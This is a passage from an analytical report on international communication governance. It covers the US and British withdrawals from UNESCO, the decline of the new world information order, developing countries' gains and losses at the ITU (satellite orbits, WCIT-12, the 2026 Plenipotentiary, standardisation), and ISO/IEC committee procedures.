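The General Accounting Office, which audits the government for Congress, examined UNESCO's management in 1984. It found too many decisions concentrated in the director-general's office, weak oversight by member states, long delays in filling posts and little serious evaluation of programmes. Some of UNESCO's supporters also criticised it. Humanists International, which considered American membership indispensable, conceded that UNESCO had been seriously mismanaged. Claude Cheysson, the French foreign minister, called the planned American withdrawal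 a "terrible and unwarranted blow" but deplored UNESCO's mistakes and excesses.

On 20 December 1984 Shultz confirmed the decision to leave UNESCO. He wrote that the year's changes were not enough, but that further reform might bring the United States back. *The United States Withdrawal from UNESCO* contains the correspondence and UNESCO's response. Washington replaced its delegation with an observer mission and planned a panel of prominent Americans to report on reform.

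Other countries had left UNESCO before. Poland, Hungary and Czechoslovakia stopped taking part in 1952 and 1953 and returned in 1954. Poland had complained that UNESCO had become a "docile instrument of the cold war". South Africa left at the end of 1956 over UNESCO's publications on race, and Portugal left at the end of 1972 over its colonies. None of them had paid much. South Africa's dues for its last year were $73,560, while the American contribution for 1984 was $43,087,500, about a quarter of the budget.

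The United States left UNESCO halfway through a two-year budget. M'Bow asked four lawyers whether it still owed its dues for 1985. Three thought it did, and the fourth thought the obligation ended with membership. Shultz had already written that US credits with UNESCO would cover any debt the United States knew of. In February 1985 the Executive Board asked M'Bow to cut staff and other costs and to open an account for voluntary contributions. It also recommended against raising other members' dues to fill the gap.

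Officials on both sides had a recent example of Washington leaving a UN agency as a tactic and then returning. The United States left the International Labour Organisation, the UN agency for workers' rights, in November 1977 and rejoined in 1980. While the United States was out, the agency cut its planned programme by 21.7 per cent and collected almost $6.5 million from other governments, including $1 million each from Iraq and Japan. After the United States rejoined, the agency used American dues to repay much of what it had borrowed to get through.

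Britain gave notice in December 1984 that it would leave UNESCO and left at the end of 1985, although the House of Commons foreign affairs committee had advised the government to stay. Singapore left on the same day. Most other Western governments remained and pressed for reform.

### UNESCO changes its strategy

M'Bow's second term ended in 1987, and the members chose Federico Mayor, a Spanish biochemist and former education minister, as the next director-general. Mayor wanted the United States and Britain back, and the communication programme was an obvious obstacle.

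In November 1989 UNESCO's General Conference adopted a new communication strategy by consensus. It committed the organization to encouraging the free flow of information between and within countries, promoting its wider and better balanced dissemination "without any obstacle to freedom of expression", and strengthening the ability of developing countries to communicate. The call for "wider and better balanced" dissemination came from the 1978 declaration, and the commitment to developing countries restated the least disputed of the South's demands. The members dropped the aim of defining a new order, along with the suggestion that states should have a role in judging the press.

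Eighteen months later, from 29 April to 3 May 1991, the United Nations and UNESCO held a seminar for African journalists in Windhoek, the capital of newly independent Namibia. *The Windhoek Declaration* (UNESCO, 1991) opens by citing the 1989 decision. The participants called for an independent press, meaning one free from political and economic control and from control of the materials and infrastructure that newspapers need. They also called for a pluralistic press, meaning an end to monopolies of any kind. They noted that at least 17 African journalists, editors or publishers were in prison.

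The African journalists at Windhoek shared the old complaint about equipment and monopolies, but directed much of it at African governments, which often controlled the newsprint and the presses. They asked foreign donors to support state media only in countries that guaranteed freedom of expression. American officials had attached similar conditions to aid in 1978, and some Southern governments had seen them as pressure. UNESCO's General Conference, where governments vote, endorsed the Windhoek declaration later in 1991.

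### Did the order threaten press freedom?

In the mid-1970s, the press faced a real threat because a majority at UNESCO was ready to make states responsible for what their media did abroad. By the time the United States left, Western delegates had defeated or diluted the proposals that worried them most. The 1978 declaration had no article on state responsibility, the Belgrade resolution included press freedom, and Gaborit's plan had made no progress. By 1983 UNESCO's members were calling the order an "evolving and continuous process", a phrase vague enough for almost any government to accept.

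Jim Leach, a Republican congressman who led the opposition to withdrawal, thought the timing made no sense. American Theatre (1985) quotes him as saying that "we have prevailed on every major issue facing UNESCO in recent years". Leach added that it was hard to see how an empty chair would better protect American views.

Supporters of the US exit could reply that the proposals kept coming back. Venezuela won a vote in 1980 for studies that might lead to another declaration, and the 1983 cable included a complaint that UNESCO was still pressing for the order. Vigilance may also have kept the texts mild. These are good reasons to oppose the proposals, but they do less to explain why the United States left when it did, since it had stayed through the more dangerous years of 1976 and 1978.

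Nordenstreng argues that the new information order was an idealistic instrument of diplomacy and that no Third World dictator used it as an excuse to suppress the media. That is too generous, since Idi Amin's delegate used UNESCO's 1978 conference to blame a hostile foreign press for Uganda's reputation. Still, governments that jailed journalists did so under their own laws and didn't need UNESCO's permission.

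### A campaign by the press and think tanks?

American newspapers gave their readers a narrow picture of UNESCO. The National News Council, a body that investigated complaints against the American press, collected about 450 news stories and 200 editorials on the Belgrade conference. A. H. Raskin, who published the results in 1981, found that none of the stories covered UNESCO's main work, such as literacy. Most editorials were hostile. News organisations had a direct interest in the dispute, but few told readers so.

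The Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank in Washington, was pressing for American withdrawal from UNESCO as the review ended. On 5 December 1983, *The U.S. and UNESCO* (Geran, 1983) described the coming weeks as crucial to American policy. A year later, *UNESCO - Time To Leave* (Lasater, 1984) urged the administration to go through with the withdrawal. Owen Harries, a former Australian ambassador to UNESCO who worked with the foundation, called M'Bow "extraordinarily biased" in *Time*. The magazine also reported that the *New York Times* and the *Washington Post* welcomed the decision to leave.

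Some scholars regard the media companies' interests as the real cause. *The MacBride Report: Its Value to a New Generation* (Calabrese, 2005) states that it was clear to all involved that Washington had acted for the big media and telecommunications companies. The review did consult the private sector, but the cable, which diplomats did not write for publication, discusses budgets, votes and Soviet influence at length and does not mention the companies' commercial interests. Publishers had also been attacking UNESCO since 1976, and neither Gerald Ford nor Jimmy Carter had taken the United States out. The publishers' campaign made leaving popular, but the withdrawal also required a president who wanted it.

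### Management, the Cold War and the United Nations

Bad management was the most widely supported charge against UNESCO, but later events suggest it was not the main cause. Auditors, allies and sympathisers all made the charge, and in February 1985 the Executive Board itself decided to consider whether past evaluation had shown continuing activities to be effective before making recommendations about them. M'Bow left in 1987 and the communication strategy changed in 1989, yet in 1990 the State Department advised against returning. In 1993, after auditors had found real improvement, a government review recommended going back, but President Bill Clinton declined, citing the cost. If management had been decisive, the United States would probably have returned about a decade sooner.

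Nordenstreng believes that the cause lay outside UNESCO, and he calls the idea that the information order alone explains the exits "a myth celebrated by the Western lobbies". In his account, Reagan and Margaret Thatcher were warning the rest of the world that they would not let a majority of poorer states outvote them. A former Carter administration official called UNESCO "the Grenada of the United Nations", after the Caribbean island that American troops invaded in October 1983, because UNESCO, too, was a small target on which a great power could demonstrate its strength.

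A 1985 law fits that reading. Congress voted to withhold part of America's dues to the United Nations and its agencies unless they weighted budget votes by each country's contribution. But the cable states that leaving UNESCO did not foreshadow a wider retreat from the UN, and the United States did stay in the other agencies. It had also quarrelled with UNESCO before Reagan. According to the Christian Science Monitor's *UNESCO ponders a future without US; other nations seek reform from within*, Ford withheld American dues for two years after UNESCO voted in 1974 to deny Israel money and exclude it from the organization's European group.

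The end of the Cold War does more to explain why the order collapsed than why countries left UNESCO. The Soviet bloc had supplied votes and drafts for the campaign against Western media. By November 1989, when UNESCO adopted its new strategy, Mikhail Gorbachev had relaxed censorship at home and the Berlin Wall was coming down. No large power at UNESCO still had a reason to defend state control of news.

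### Unpaid promises and a divided South

By 1983 developing countries had given up their strongest texts and received very little money in return. As a result, few ministries or news agencies had much to lose when the order disappeared. A well-funded programme would have given people in every region a reason to defend it. The exchange did not drive the United States out or make the countries of the South leave.

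The political basis of the campaign was also weakening. Oil prices fell in the early 1980s, and from 1982 a debt crisis left many governments in Latin America and Africa dependent on loans that Western countries largely controlled, which made it harder for them to confront Washington over news. They had also never agreed on what they wanted. Yugoslavia, which had started the non-aligned news pool, broke up in 1991. The Windhoek meeting exposed a division that diplomats had largely hidden, between Southern governments and the journalists who worked under them.

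The dates suggest that the US withdrawal from UNESCO and the failure of the information order were separate events. The Reagan administration left mainly because it disliked being outvoted, and UNESCO's poor management and the press campaign made that decision easy to defend. The information order failed more slowly, because it depended entirely on a majority in one organisation. Newspapers could sell copies and governments could trade without the Belgrade principles, so once the majority lost interest, nobody else was using them.

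### Returns and new exits

| Country | Gave notice | Left | Returned |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | December 1983 | End of 1984 | October 2003 |
| Britain | December 1984 | End of 1985 | July 1997 |
| Singapore | December 1984 | End of 1985 | October 2007 |
| United States | October 2017 | End of 2018 | July 2023 |
| United States | July 2025 | Due at the end of 2026 | |

Britain rejoined UNESCO within weeks of Tony Blair's Labour government taking office. President George W. Bush announced the American return in September 2002, in the same speech in which he asked the UN General Assembly to act against Iraq. He said that UNESCO had reformed.

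The next quarrel was about Palestine, which UNESCO's members admitted as a state in 2011 by 107 votes to 14, with 52 abstentions. American law forbids funding for UN bodies that admit Palestine as a state, so the United States, which was paying about 22 per cent of UNESCO's budget, stopped its contributions. It lost its vote in 2013, according to NE Global, and in 2017 the first Trump administration announced that it would leave. Senator Jeanne Shaheen, a Democrat, said in a statement quoted by The National (2025) that China then became the largest financial contributor and increased its staff at the agency. The United States rejoined in 2023 under Joe Biden.

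On 22 July 2025 the second Trump administration again gave notice that the United States would leave UNESCO. The U.S. State Department (2025) set the departure for 31 December 2026 and said the country would remain a full member until then. *美国将退出* (凤凰网, 2026), a Chinese news report of 30 September 2026, still listed UNESCO among the bodies Washington was leaving. By early December the administration had not announced a reversal.

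Washington's stated grounds for leaving UNESCO in 2025 overlap only partly with those of 1983. Both times, it accused UNESCO of pursuing politics beyond its proper task. In its 2025 statement, it objected to "divisive social and cultural causes", to the UN's Sustainable Development Goals, which it called "a globalist, ideological agenda", and to the admission of Palestine. Cottiero and Haggard (2025) point out in *Here We Go Again* that both Democratic and Republican administrations have opposed that admission. In 2025 Washington did not complain about press freedom, the budget or management, which were central in 1983.

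UNESCO is in a stronger position than it was when the United States withdrew in 1984. UN News' *UN laments US withdrawal from its educational and cultural agency* (2025) reported that Director-General Audrey Azoulay said the organisation had expected the decision and that private contributions had doubled since 2018. The United States now supplies about 8 per cent of UNESCO's money, which Smithsonian magazine's *The U.S. Is Withdrawing From UNESCO for the Third Time* puts at some $75 million in 2025. That percentage includes voluntary gifts as well as dues, so it exaggerates the fall from 25 per cent in 1984, but the budget gap will still be much smaller.

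Nordenstreng's explanation of the first exit, a turn against multilateral bodies in general, fits the third one better. Shultz took care to reassure the rest of the UN, whereas the present administration has also left the World Health Organization and the UN Human Rights Council, and in January 2026 the president ordered withdrawal from 66 international organisations. The administration is considering further departures, according to the Associated Press report *US withdraws from European anti-corruption panel* (ABC News, 2026). UNESCO's members could have answered some of the complaints of 1983 by changing how they ran the organisation. It is much harder to see how they could answer an objection to the Sustainable Development Goals, which every UN member adopted in 2015.

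### What was lost and what survived

Poorer countries lost the only forum where they could put the structure of the world news trade on the agenda and win a vote. In 1990 Thérèse Paquet-Sévigny, the UN's under-secretary-general for information, said many people in the field believed that discussions of the new order had harmed international efforts. The non-aligned news pool faded away during the 1990s. UNESCO continued to write principles for new technology, and its members adopted a recommendation on the ethics of AI in 2021, when the United States was again not a member.

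The communication programme that came with the new information order survived its collapse and still makes small grants. Many of its early projects went to state agencies, but since the Windhoek Declaration it has given more grants to independent and community media.

The press-freedom side gained most. In 1993 the UN General Assembly proclaimed 3 May, the anniversary of the Windhoek Declaration, World Press Freedom Day. UNESCO, which the editors at Talloires had told to leave the press alone, now publicly condemns killings of journalists and asks governments what they have done to find the killers. It also held further regional meetings modelled on Windhoek in Asia, Latin America, the Arab world and Europe.

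The critique of unequal news flows moved to universities and campaign groups. Journalists' organisations and academics held the first MacBride Round Table in Harare in October 1989 and met every year through the 1990s to continue the debate without government involvement. Some of them argued that a new order had arrived "in reverse", built by transnational companies. Nordenstreng, who spent much of his career defending the programme, later conceded that its supporters had left the idea relatively shallow and had never properly worked out how it related to larger theories of development and dependency. In his view, opponents can easily suppress a badly defined idea once its political backers weaken.

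## What did developing countries win and lose at the ITU?

The ITU began in 1865 as a union of European telegraph administrations and joined the UN system after the Second World War. By the 1970s developing countries had a majority there, as they did at UNESCO, but they wanted more tangible things from the ITU: satellite positions, telephone lines and a share of the money from international calls. They have done better in the ITU's treaty conferences, where states vote, than in its study groups, where engineers write technical standards.

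### Treaty conferences and study groups

Governments make the ITU's binding rules at conferences. The Plenipotentiary Conference meets every four years, sets the ITU's budget and strategy, elects its leaders and can amend its founding treaties. World radiocommunication conferences revise the Radio Regulations, the treaty that divides radio frequencies among uses and governs claims to satellite orbits. Only a World Conference on International Telecommunications (WCIT) can revise the International Telecommunication Regulations (ITRs), a treaty on cross-border telephone and data services.

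Only states vote at the ITU's Plenipotentiary conferences. Pham (2026) reports in *ITU re-elects Doreen Bogdan-Martin for second term as secretary-general* that 173 states voted in the November 2026 election and 164 chose Bogdan-Martin, the American incumbent. The companies and other organisations that belong to the ITU as "sector members" are only observers. They generally do not chair meetings and have few chances to speak in the main sessions, according to the Internet Society's *Background Paper on ITU Plenipotentiary 2026* (2026). On most questions the states look for consensus and avoid counting votes.

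Study groups in the ITU's standardisation sector work differently. Each covers a field such as tariffs, optical networks or security. A member, often a company, submits a written "contribution" proposing text. An editor, usually an engineer from a company or research institute, merges the contributions into a draft, and the group discusses it until nobody maintains an objection. An ITU resolution invites sector members to join in any procedure for reaching consensus in a study group, particularly on standards. Since 2001 most technical drafts have gone through a fast procedure, in which the ITU posts the text for four weeks and it becomes a "Recommendation" if nobody comments on its substance. Texts with regulatory or policy implications still go to governments for formal consultation.

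People use some of these Recommendations every day, although no parliament had to ratify them. X.509 defines the digital certificates that web browsers use to check a site's identity, and H.264, which the ITU wrote jointly with ISO and IEC, compresses much of the world's online video.

### A place in orbit

A satellite about 36,000 kilometres above the equator orbits in the time the Earth takes to rotate, so it stays over the same point and a fixed dish can receive its signal. Room in this "geostationary" orbit is limited because neighbouring satellites on the same frequencies interfere with one another unless they are a few degrees apart.

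Under the Radio Regulations, a country that wanted an orbital position notified the ITU of its planned satellite and then resolved any interference with countries that had filed earlier. Later applicants had to fit around earlier ones, a system called "first come, first served". The United States and other countries with satellites defended it because it gave positions to those who were ready to use them. They also expected better technology to make room for more satellites. Developing countries feared that by the time they could afford a satellite, others would hold the useful positions above them.

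A group of equatorial countries that included Colombia, Indonesia and Kenya went further in the Bogotá Declaration of December 1976, claiming sovereignty over the stretches of orbit above their territory. Almost every other government rejected the claim because the Outer Space Treaty of 1967 forbids states to appropriate any part of space.

Most developing countries wanted a plan that would divide positions and frequencies among all countries in advance, whether or not they could launch anything yet. The ITU's members had set a precedent in 1977 by sharing out channels and positions for satellite television in Europe, Africa, Asia and Oceania, and they did the same for the Americas in 1983. An ITU treaty of 1973 had also described the orbit as a limited natural resource to which countries should have equitable access. In 1979 developing countries secured a resolution to hold a conference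 that would guarantee such access in practice.

The conference met in Geneva in two sessions, in 1985 and 1988. In 1985 the delegates decided how much of the spectrum to plan. The industrial countries would not give up the frequency bands their satellites already used, so as a compromise the delegates limited the plan to satellites that link fixed ground stations, and to "expansion bands" that hardly anybody was using, with 800 megahertz in each direction. In 1988 they wrote the plan. It gave every member state at least one orbital position, with enough capacity to serve its own territory. A country keeps its reservation even if it leaves the position empty. The ordinary bands stayed first come, first served.

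Both sides accepted this plan, and it is still part of the Radio Regulations. The countries that already had satellites lost nothing they were using, so the plan was easy for them to grant. It was a legal gain for the South, because countries that started late no longer depended on the goodwill of those that had filed earlier.

Few developing countries have used their reservations. A geostationary satellite, including launch and insurance, often costs several hundred million dollars, and a position designed to cover one small country serves too few customers to repay that. Equipment for the planned bands was also less common than equipment for the ordinary ones. Most governments and broadcasters in these countries have therefore rented capacity from foreign or regional operators. Tonga, with about 100,000 people, did better under the first-come, first-served system. At the end of the 1980s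 it filed claims to 16 positions over the Pacific, settled for fewer after established operators protested, and leased them to foreign companies.

The reservations also degraded as other satellites filled nearby positions. In 2019 a radiocommunication conference let countries whose reserved television positions had degraded badly, many of them African, apply for replacements ahead of other applicants.

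The dispute has since spread to low orbits, where no country has a reserved share and one American company, SpaceX, operates thousands of satellites. ITU's *Final Report of the Expert Group on ITRs* (2026) lists a paper from Côte d'Ivoire, Cameroon, South Africa and Tanzania on the difficulties that such satellite services raise. In June 2026 European governments declared their support for equitable access to frequencies and orbits in the Council of the EU's *EU Lines to Take in view of the ITU Plenipotentiary Conference 2026* (2026). They proposed to achieve this by having everyone comply with the existing Radio Regulations, which offers much less than the planned shares of 1988.

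### The Maitland report and the development bureau

The ITU's 1982 Plenipotentiary Conference in Nairobi set up an independent commission on the shortage of telephones in poor countries, led by Sir Donald Maitland, a British diplomat. Its report, *The Missing Link*, came out in January 1985. Three-quarters of the world's 600 million telephones were in nine industrial countries, and Tokyo had more telephones than all of Africa. The commission wanted virtually everyone to be within easy reach of a telephone by the early 21st century, and estimated that developing countries needed about $12 billion of investment a year. It suggested that governments set aside a small part of the revenue from calls between rich and poor countries to pay for networks in the poor ones.

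Governments never adopted the levy on calls. In 1985 they created a centre for telecommunications development, but they left it to depend on donations, as they had with UNESCO's communication programme, and it received few. At the next Plenipotentiary, in Nice in 1989, developing countries won a permanent Telecommunication Development Bureau within the ITU, with an elected director and money from the regular budget. A reorganisation in 1992 made development one of the ITU's three sectors, alongside radio and standards.

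The bureau trains officials, advises regulators and helps to plan networks, but its budget has always been tiny compared with the sum Maitland named. Mobile operators, many of them private, provided most of the telephones as they spread quickly across Africa and Asia from the late 1990s. ITU (2025) estimated that 2.2 billion people were still offline when its development conference met in Baku in November 2025.

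Developing countries meanwhile lost a source of income that had worked much like Maitland's levy. For each international call, the caller's telephone company paid the company that delivered it, at an agreed "accounting rate". Americans made many more calls to poorer countries than they received from them, and by the mid-1990s American companies were paying out more than $5 billion a year net. In 1997 the US Federal Communications Commission capped these payments at 15 to 23 cents a minute, depending on the receiving country's income. Many governments protested that the companies at both ends, or the ITU, should set such rates. An American court upheld the caps, and the payments fell. A majority at the ITU could not stop this, because the United States was regulating its own companies.

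### Dubai, 2012

Governments had last revised the ITRs in 1988, when most countries had a single national telephone company. By 2012 many calls had moved to the internet and bypassed the old payment system. Many governments wanted a new treaty to restore some revenue and give states more say over the internet, which private bodies largely ran. WCIT-12 opened in Dubai on 3 December 2012. According to the ITU closing release, almost 1,600 delegates from 151 member states attended to consider 1,275 proposals.

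The most contested of these concerned the internet. An association of European telephone companies, ETNO, wanted the internet to adopt the telephone rule that the sending side pays. Some African and Arab governments were interested because a company such as Google would have had to pay the networks that carried its videos. Critics replied that such a company might stop serving countries whose users brought in little revenue. Russia, backed by China, Saudi Arabia and others, drafted a text that gave states equal rights to manage internet names, numbers and addresses. The text leaked during the conference and its sponsors withdrew it. Other proposals, on network security and spam, worried human rights groups because a government can hardly filter spam without inspecting messages.

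Opponents won most of these arguments before anybody voted. Delegates left the payment rule out of the treaty and weakened the articles on security and spam, as Scoop's *Disaster averted, but still a lot not to like* reported. Access Now, a digital rights group, agreed that the final text left out the proposals that most threatened an open internet, but warned that some clauses could help governments justify more control. The treaty's articles do not mention the internet by name.

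The conference broke down over a resolution and a line in the preamble. After more than a week of stalemate, the chair, Mohamed Nasser Al Ghanim of the United Arab Emirates, offered a compromise package. According to the ITU transcript of 13 December, he told the plenary that the last draft he had received had "multiple square brackets within square brackets", which mark wording that delegates dispute. The package included a non-binding resolution that invited governments to discuss internet policy at the ITU and repeated a phrase from the World Summit on the Information Society of 2003–05 about the equal role of all governments. Intellectual Property Watch's *WCIT split after split vote on internet governance resolution* (2012) describes how Al Ghanim asked for a "sense of the room" in a late session, delegates raised their name plates, and he declared the resolution adopted by the majority.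 New Zealand, Sweden and Spain put reservations on record, and Al Ghanim insisted that he had not held a vote.

Delegations next disagreed over which rights the preamble should include. Western countries wanted it to commit states to carry out the regulations in line with their human rights obligations. ITU's *Conference concludes in Dubai* reports that other delegations found this incomplete without a right of states to access international telecommunication services. Countries under American sanctions, such as Sudan and Cuba, had complained that foreign companies cut off their services. HumanIPO reported that China, Algeria and Iran objected to the human rights wording. Iran then called for a formal vote on the right of access and won it by 77 to 33, with eight abstentions, according to EDRi's *WCIT*.

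The vote finally led several Western governments to reject the treaty. Terry Kramer, the head of the American delegation, said the United States could not support a treaty "inconsistent with the multi-stakeholder model of Internet governance", under which companies, engineers and civil society make decisions alongside governments. LIRNEasia's *Who signed ITRs and who did not* (2012) lists a dozen countries that then gave similar warnings, including Britain, Sweden, Kenya and Costa Rica. Egypt and Qatar were also on the list, but both eventually signed.

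Of the 144 delegations with the right to sign the treaty, 89 did so on 14 December. The 55 that did not included the United States, Japan and every member of the European Union. According to eWeek's *WCIT Treaty Talks End in Dubai With Walkout of U.S., Allies*, their main reason was opposition to any ITU role in running the internet, especially through a resolution they had not agreed to.

The split did not quite follow the line between North and South. India, Kenya, Colombia, Costa Rica, Chile, Peru and the Philippines did not sign, while South Korea, Mexico and Turkey, all members of the OECD, did. Fierce Wireless' *Fear and loathing at the WCIT* lists China, Indonesia, Singapore and Vietnam among the Asian and Pacific countries that signed, and Australia and India among those that refused. Several of the Southern countries that did not sign had growing internet industries, or officials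 who already worked closely with engineers and civil society groups on internet policy.

The treaty contained much that nobody disputed. It included provisions on clearer mobile roaming prices, better access for people with disabilities and more efficient energy use, and a separate resolution promised special attention to landlocked countries and small islands, according to the ITU history of the conference. Nearly every state would probably have agreed to all this. But the majority also insisted on a resolution without legal force and a preamble clause that obliged nobody to restore any service, and as a result the treaty covered neither the largest internet companies nor most of the world's richest markets.

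### Two treaties at once

The new regulations took effect in January 2015 for the countries that had accepted them. The others remain bound by the 1988 version, which also governs dealings between the two sets of countries. ITU members have since reviewed the regulations in three expert groups, with chairs from Mexico, Zambia and Egypt. These groups met 16 times between 2017 and January 2026. The last group reported in March 2026 that it had no consensus on what to do.

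ITU members could not agree on whether anyone uses the regulations. European governments asked operators in their region and found none that did, nor any company that had had problems because there were two treaties. Post-Soviet governments also surveyed operators and found some that cite the regulations in their contracts. Both results may be right, because telephone companies in Western Europe deal with one another under ordinary commercial contracts, while some elsewhere still settle accounts in the older way. The dispute in Dubai does not seem to have disrupted anyone's calls.

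The expert group's report lists four options without choosing between them: suspend the discussion permanently, suspend it until there is consensus, appoint another expert group, or hold a new conference to revise or abolish the regulations. Some members wanted a revised treaty to cover subjects such as satellite constellations, data protection and artificial intelligence. Others thought a treaty too rigid for technology that changes so fast. Richard Hill, a former ITU official, proposed that states ensure AI systems never have full autonomous control over critical telecommunications infrastructure.

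In an annex to the report, the Regional Commonwealth in the field of Communications (RCC), which groups Russia and other post-Soviet states, argued for a new conference. It said that some countries already write technology treaties that outsiders cannot join and then block the same work at the ITU, which leaves developing countries, most of them outside such groups, without rules. In its view, parties that want to update a treaty should be free to do so without those that have lost interest. RCC's *Final Meeting of ITU Expert Group on International Telecommunication Regulations Concludes* (2026) lists Belarus, Tajikistan and the Russian operators MegaFon and Rostelecom among those that submitted proposals on the next steps.

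The complaint about closed clubs is fair, since the European Union makes its own digital law and expects others to adapt to it. But the remedy repeats what happened in 2012, when the parties that wanted new rules went ahead and adopted rules that bound only themselves.

### Doha, 2026

The argument went to the Plenipotentiary Conference that met in Doha from 9 to 27 November 2026. The European Union had decided in June to oppose both a new WCIT and any substantive revision of the regulations. The Internet Society, a non-profit that promotes an open internet, also opposed a new conference, arguing that it would revive the split of 2012. Two days before the Doha meeting opened, a group of African countries filed an amendment to the resolution that governs the review, according to CircleID's *ITU Meeting in Doha to Consider Proposals Affecting Global Internet Governance*. China, the Arab states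 and the Asia-Pacific group had already submitted proposals on internet addresses and domain names, and the United States had proposed rewriting the ITU's resolution on AI.

The Plenipotentiary conference ended in consensus, at least in public. IT-Online's *Governments strengthen global cooperation on digital technologies* (2026) reports that more than 3,000 delegates took part and that the agreed priorities include AI standards and help for developing countries to build the skills to use AI. CircleID's *ITU Sets Four-Year Priorities for Network Resilience, Connectivity and AI Standards* reports that 179 of the 194 member states attended and 158 signed the final acts. A far higher share signed than in Dubai, but a Plenipotentiary's final acts mostly concern the ITU's own work and budget, and states can attach reservations when they sign.

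Outsiders could watch the main sessions of the Dubai conference live on the web, and saw the debate go wrong. But the ITU's closing announcement gave no details of what the delegates had decided about the regulations, and only authorised users could open the provisional text.

### Who writes the technical text

Outside the conferences, ITU study groups and their working parties meet throughout the year. Developing countries cannot rely on their majority there, because these groups almost never vote. A delegation influences the text by submitting a contribution, defending it in the meeting and returning to later meetings, perhaps for two years or more. Whoever brings the first draft decides what it defines and which cases it covers, and everyone else has to argue for changes.

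From 2022 to 2024, the ITU's standardisation sector had 11 study groups. None had a chair from sub-Saharan Africa, although the region has about a quarter of the ITU's member states. Five chairs came from East Asia: two from Japan, two from South Korea and one from China. Britain, France, Canada, India, Mexico and Egypt had one each. Several chairs worked for companies, including Huawei of China, NEC and KDDI of Japan, and Ericsson's Canadian arm. Egypt's chair led the group on tariffs, which has long drawn many African delegates because it deals with what operators pay one another.

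Contributions are even more lopsided. The *Wall Street Journal* reported in 2021 that China had submitted 830 technical documents on wired communications to the ITU in 2019, more than the next three countries, South Korea, the United States and Japan, combined. The figure measures effort better than influence, since a group may merge, rewrite or ignore a contribution. American companies also prefer to do much of their internet work elsewhere, notably at the Internet Engineering Task Force, where anyone can take part without paying for membership. Still, China's example shows that a developing country can become a leading author of standards if it has large equipment makers and a government willing to back them. Houlin Zhao of China also headed the ITU's standardisation bureau from 1999 to 2006 and was later secretary-general for eight years.

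Member states far outnumber sector members at meetings of the ITU's governing bodies. ITU (2026) counted 125 member states and seven sector members attending that spring's Council session in Geneva in person, although the organisation has more than 1,000 members from industry and universities. Companies save their experts' time for the meetings that write specifications.

### The standardisation gap

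In 2002 the ITU's Plenipotentiary Conference in Marrakesh adopted Resolution 123, on "bridging the standardization gap" between developed and developing countries. The standardisation sector's own assembly adopted a similar resolution in 2004.

The programme that grew out of these resolutions pays for some delegates from poorer countries to travel to meetings. It also trains them to draft and defend contributions, partly through mock negotiations, and advises governments on how to organise a national standards secretariat. Several study groups have regional groups in which, for example, African countries can prepare a common position. Global Partners Digital's *International Telecommunication Union* explains that these groups exist to make standards reflect regional needs. Companies from the poorest countries can join the standardisation sector for 3,975 Swiss francs a year, an eighth of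 the usual minimum.

Evaluation of the programme has been weak. *Measuring and Reducing the Standards Gap*, a study the ITU published in 2009, offered countries a scale for assessing their own capacity, from using standards made elsewhere to writing them. Since then the ITU has mostly reported on the programme's activities, such as fellowships granted, people trained and regional groups formed. These figures show that more people from the South have been able to attend. Nobody seems to have published a test of whether they changed any Recommendations. Such a test would need to trace their contributions into the final texts and compare countries that received help with similar ones that did not.

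The programme's design gives some reason for doubt. A fellowship usually covers one person for one meeting, but a draft can take years, and an equipment maker may send the same engineers throughout. Officials in small ministries also change jobs and take their expertise with them. Training helps a country such as India or Egypt, which has a large regulator and some industry, more than one where a single official covers the whole ITU.

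### Facial recognition

In December 2019 the *Financial Times* reported on leaked documents showing that the Chinese companies ZTE, Dahua and China Telecom were proposing ITU standards for facial recognition and video monitoring. The drafts went beyond technical matters such as image formats to describe uses, including police searches for suspects in public places and checks on whether employees had come to work. One draft listed race among the features a database should record. Human rights lawyers objected that this was policy written as a technical specification, and that hardly any experts on privacy or human rights attended the meetings.

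ITU members had already approved requirements for "intelligent visual surveillance" in 2015. Companies from many countries write standards around their own products, and a common format helps buyers, who can replace one supplier's cameras with another's. Critics objected that these drafts treated disputed uses of the technology as normal, and that few participants had any reason to raise the issue.

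The *Financial Times* also reported that governments in Africa, the Middle East and Asia commonly adopt ITU standards as policy. Richard Wingfield, a human rights lawyer, told the paper that African states tended to go along with what China and the ITU put forward because they lacked the resources to develop their own standards. That is plausible, but there is little evidence that African governments adopted these standards, and they were buying the equipment anyway. Huawei had begun installing a camera network for the Kenyan police in Nairobi and Mombasa by 2015, and in 2019 Uganda's police confirmed that they were buying a $126 million Huawei system. That year, Steven Feldstein of the Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank, counted 63 countries with AI surveillance technology from Chinese companies and 32 with technology from American ones. Loans, price and the supplier's offer to build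 the whole system explain these purchases better than ITU standards do. Standards may matter more later, when a government copies the requirements for a tender from an ITU text that its supplier helped to draft.

Any member may comment on drafts, so African governments could have objected to these, but they needed people who would read them and know what to ask for. By contrast, when the Chinese company Huawei and its partners asked the ITU in 2019 to start work on "New IP", a replacement for the internet's basic protocols, European governments, the United States and the internet's own engineering bodies sent detailed criticism. They argued that the plan duplicated work under way elsewhere and would give network operators, many of them state-owned, more control over what users could do. By the end of 2020 the study groups had declined to take it up.

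## Who takes part in ISO and IEC committees, and who decides?

In ISO and IEC, experts draft a standard in a working group, and national standards bodies then vote on it, with one vote per country. Each national body also chooses the experts who take part for its country. It may be a government agency, as in India and Kenya, or a private association, as in the United States. ISO and IEC combine two methods that the ITU uses separately. At the ITU, governments vote on treaties, while engineers agree on technical standards in study groups that almost never vote.

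A national body can join a committee as a participating member (P-member) or an observer (O-member). P-members must vote on the committee's proposals and drafts and contribute to its meetings. O-members receive the documents and may comment and attend meetings. JTC 1, the joint ISO/IEC committee for information technology, has a subcommittee, SC 42, that writes AI standards. SC 42 had 49 P-members and 26 O-members in September 2025 (ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42, *SC 42 Business Plan 2025*, 2025).

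### From proposal to publication

ISO and IEC have followed a single set of procedures since 5 October 2026, a change ISO (2026) announced to its members in a letter that May. The *ISO/IEC Directives, Part 1* (ISO/IEC, 2026), which sets out these procedures, divides the making of a standard into stages.

| Stage | What happens | Who decides |
|---|---|---|
| Proposal | National bodies vote on whether to start a project, usually over 12 weeks | Two-thirds of the P-members voting; in a committee of SC 42's size, at least five of those in favour must also nominate experts |
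| Preparation | Experts write a working draft | The working group, by consensus |
| Committee | National bodies comment on the draft for at least eight weeks | The committee's chair, who judges whether there is consensus |
| Enquiry | All national bodies, including those outside the committee, vote over 12 weeks | The voting thresholds explained below |
| Approval | All national bodies vote on the final text over six weeks | The same thresholds |

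A text that passes the enquiry vote and needs no technical changes goes straight to publication. ISO and IEC now cancel any project that does not reach approval within 36 months, unless it gets an extension of up to a year.

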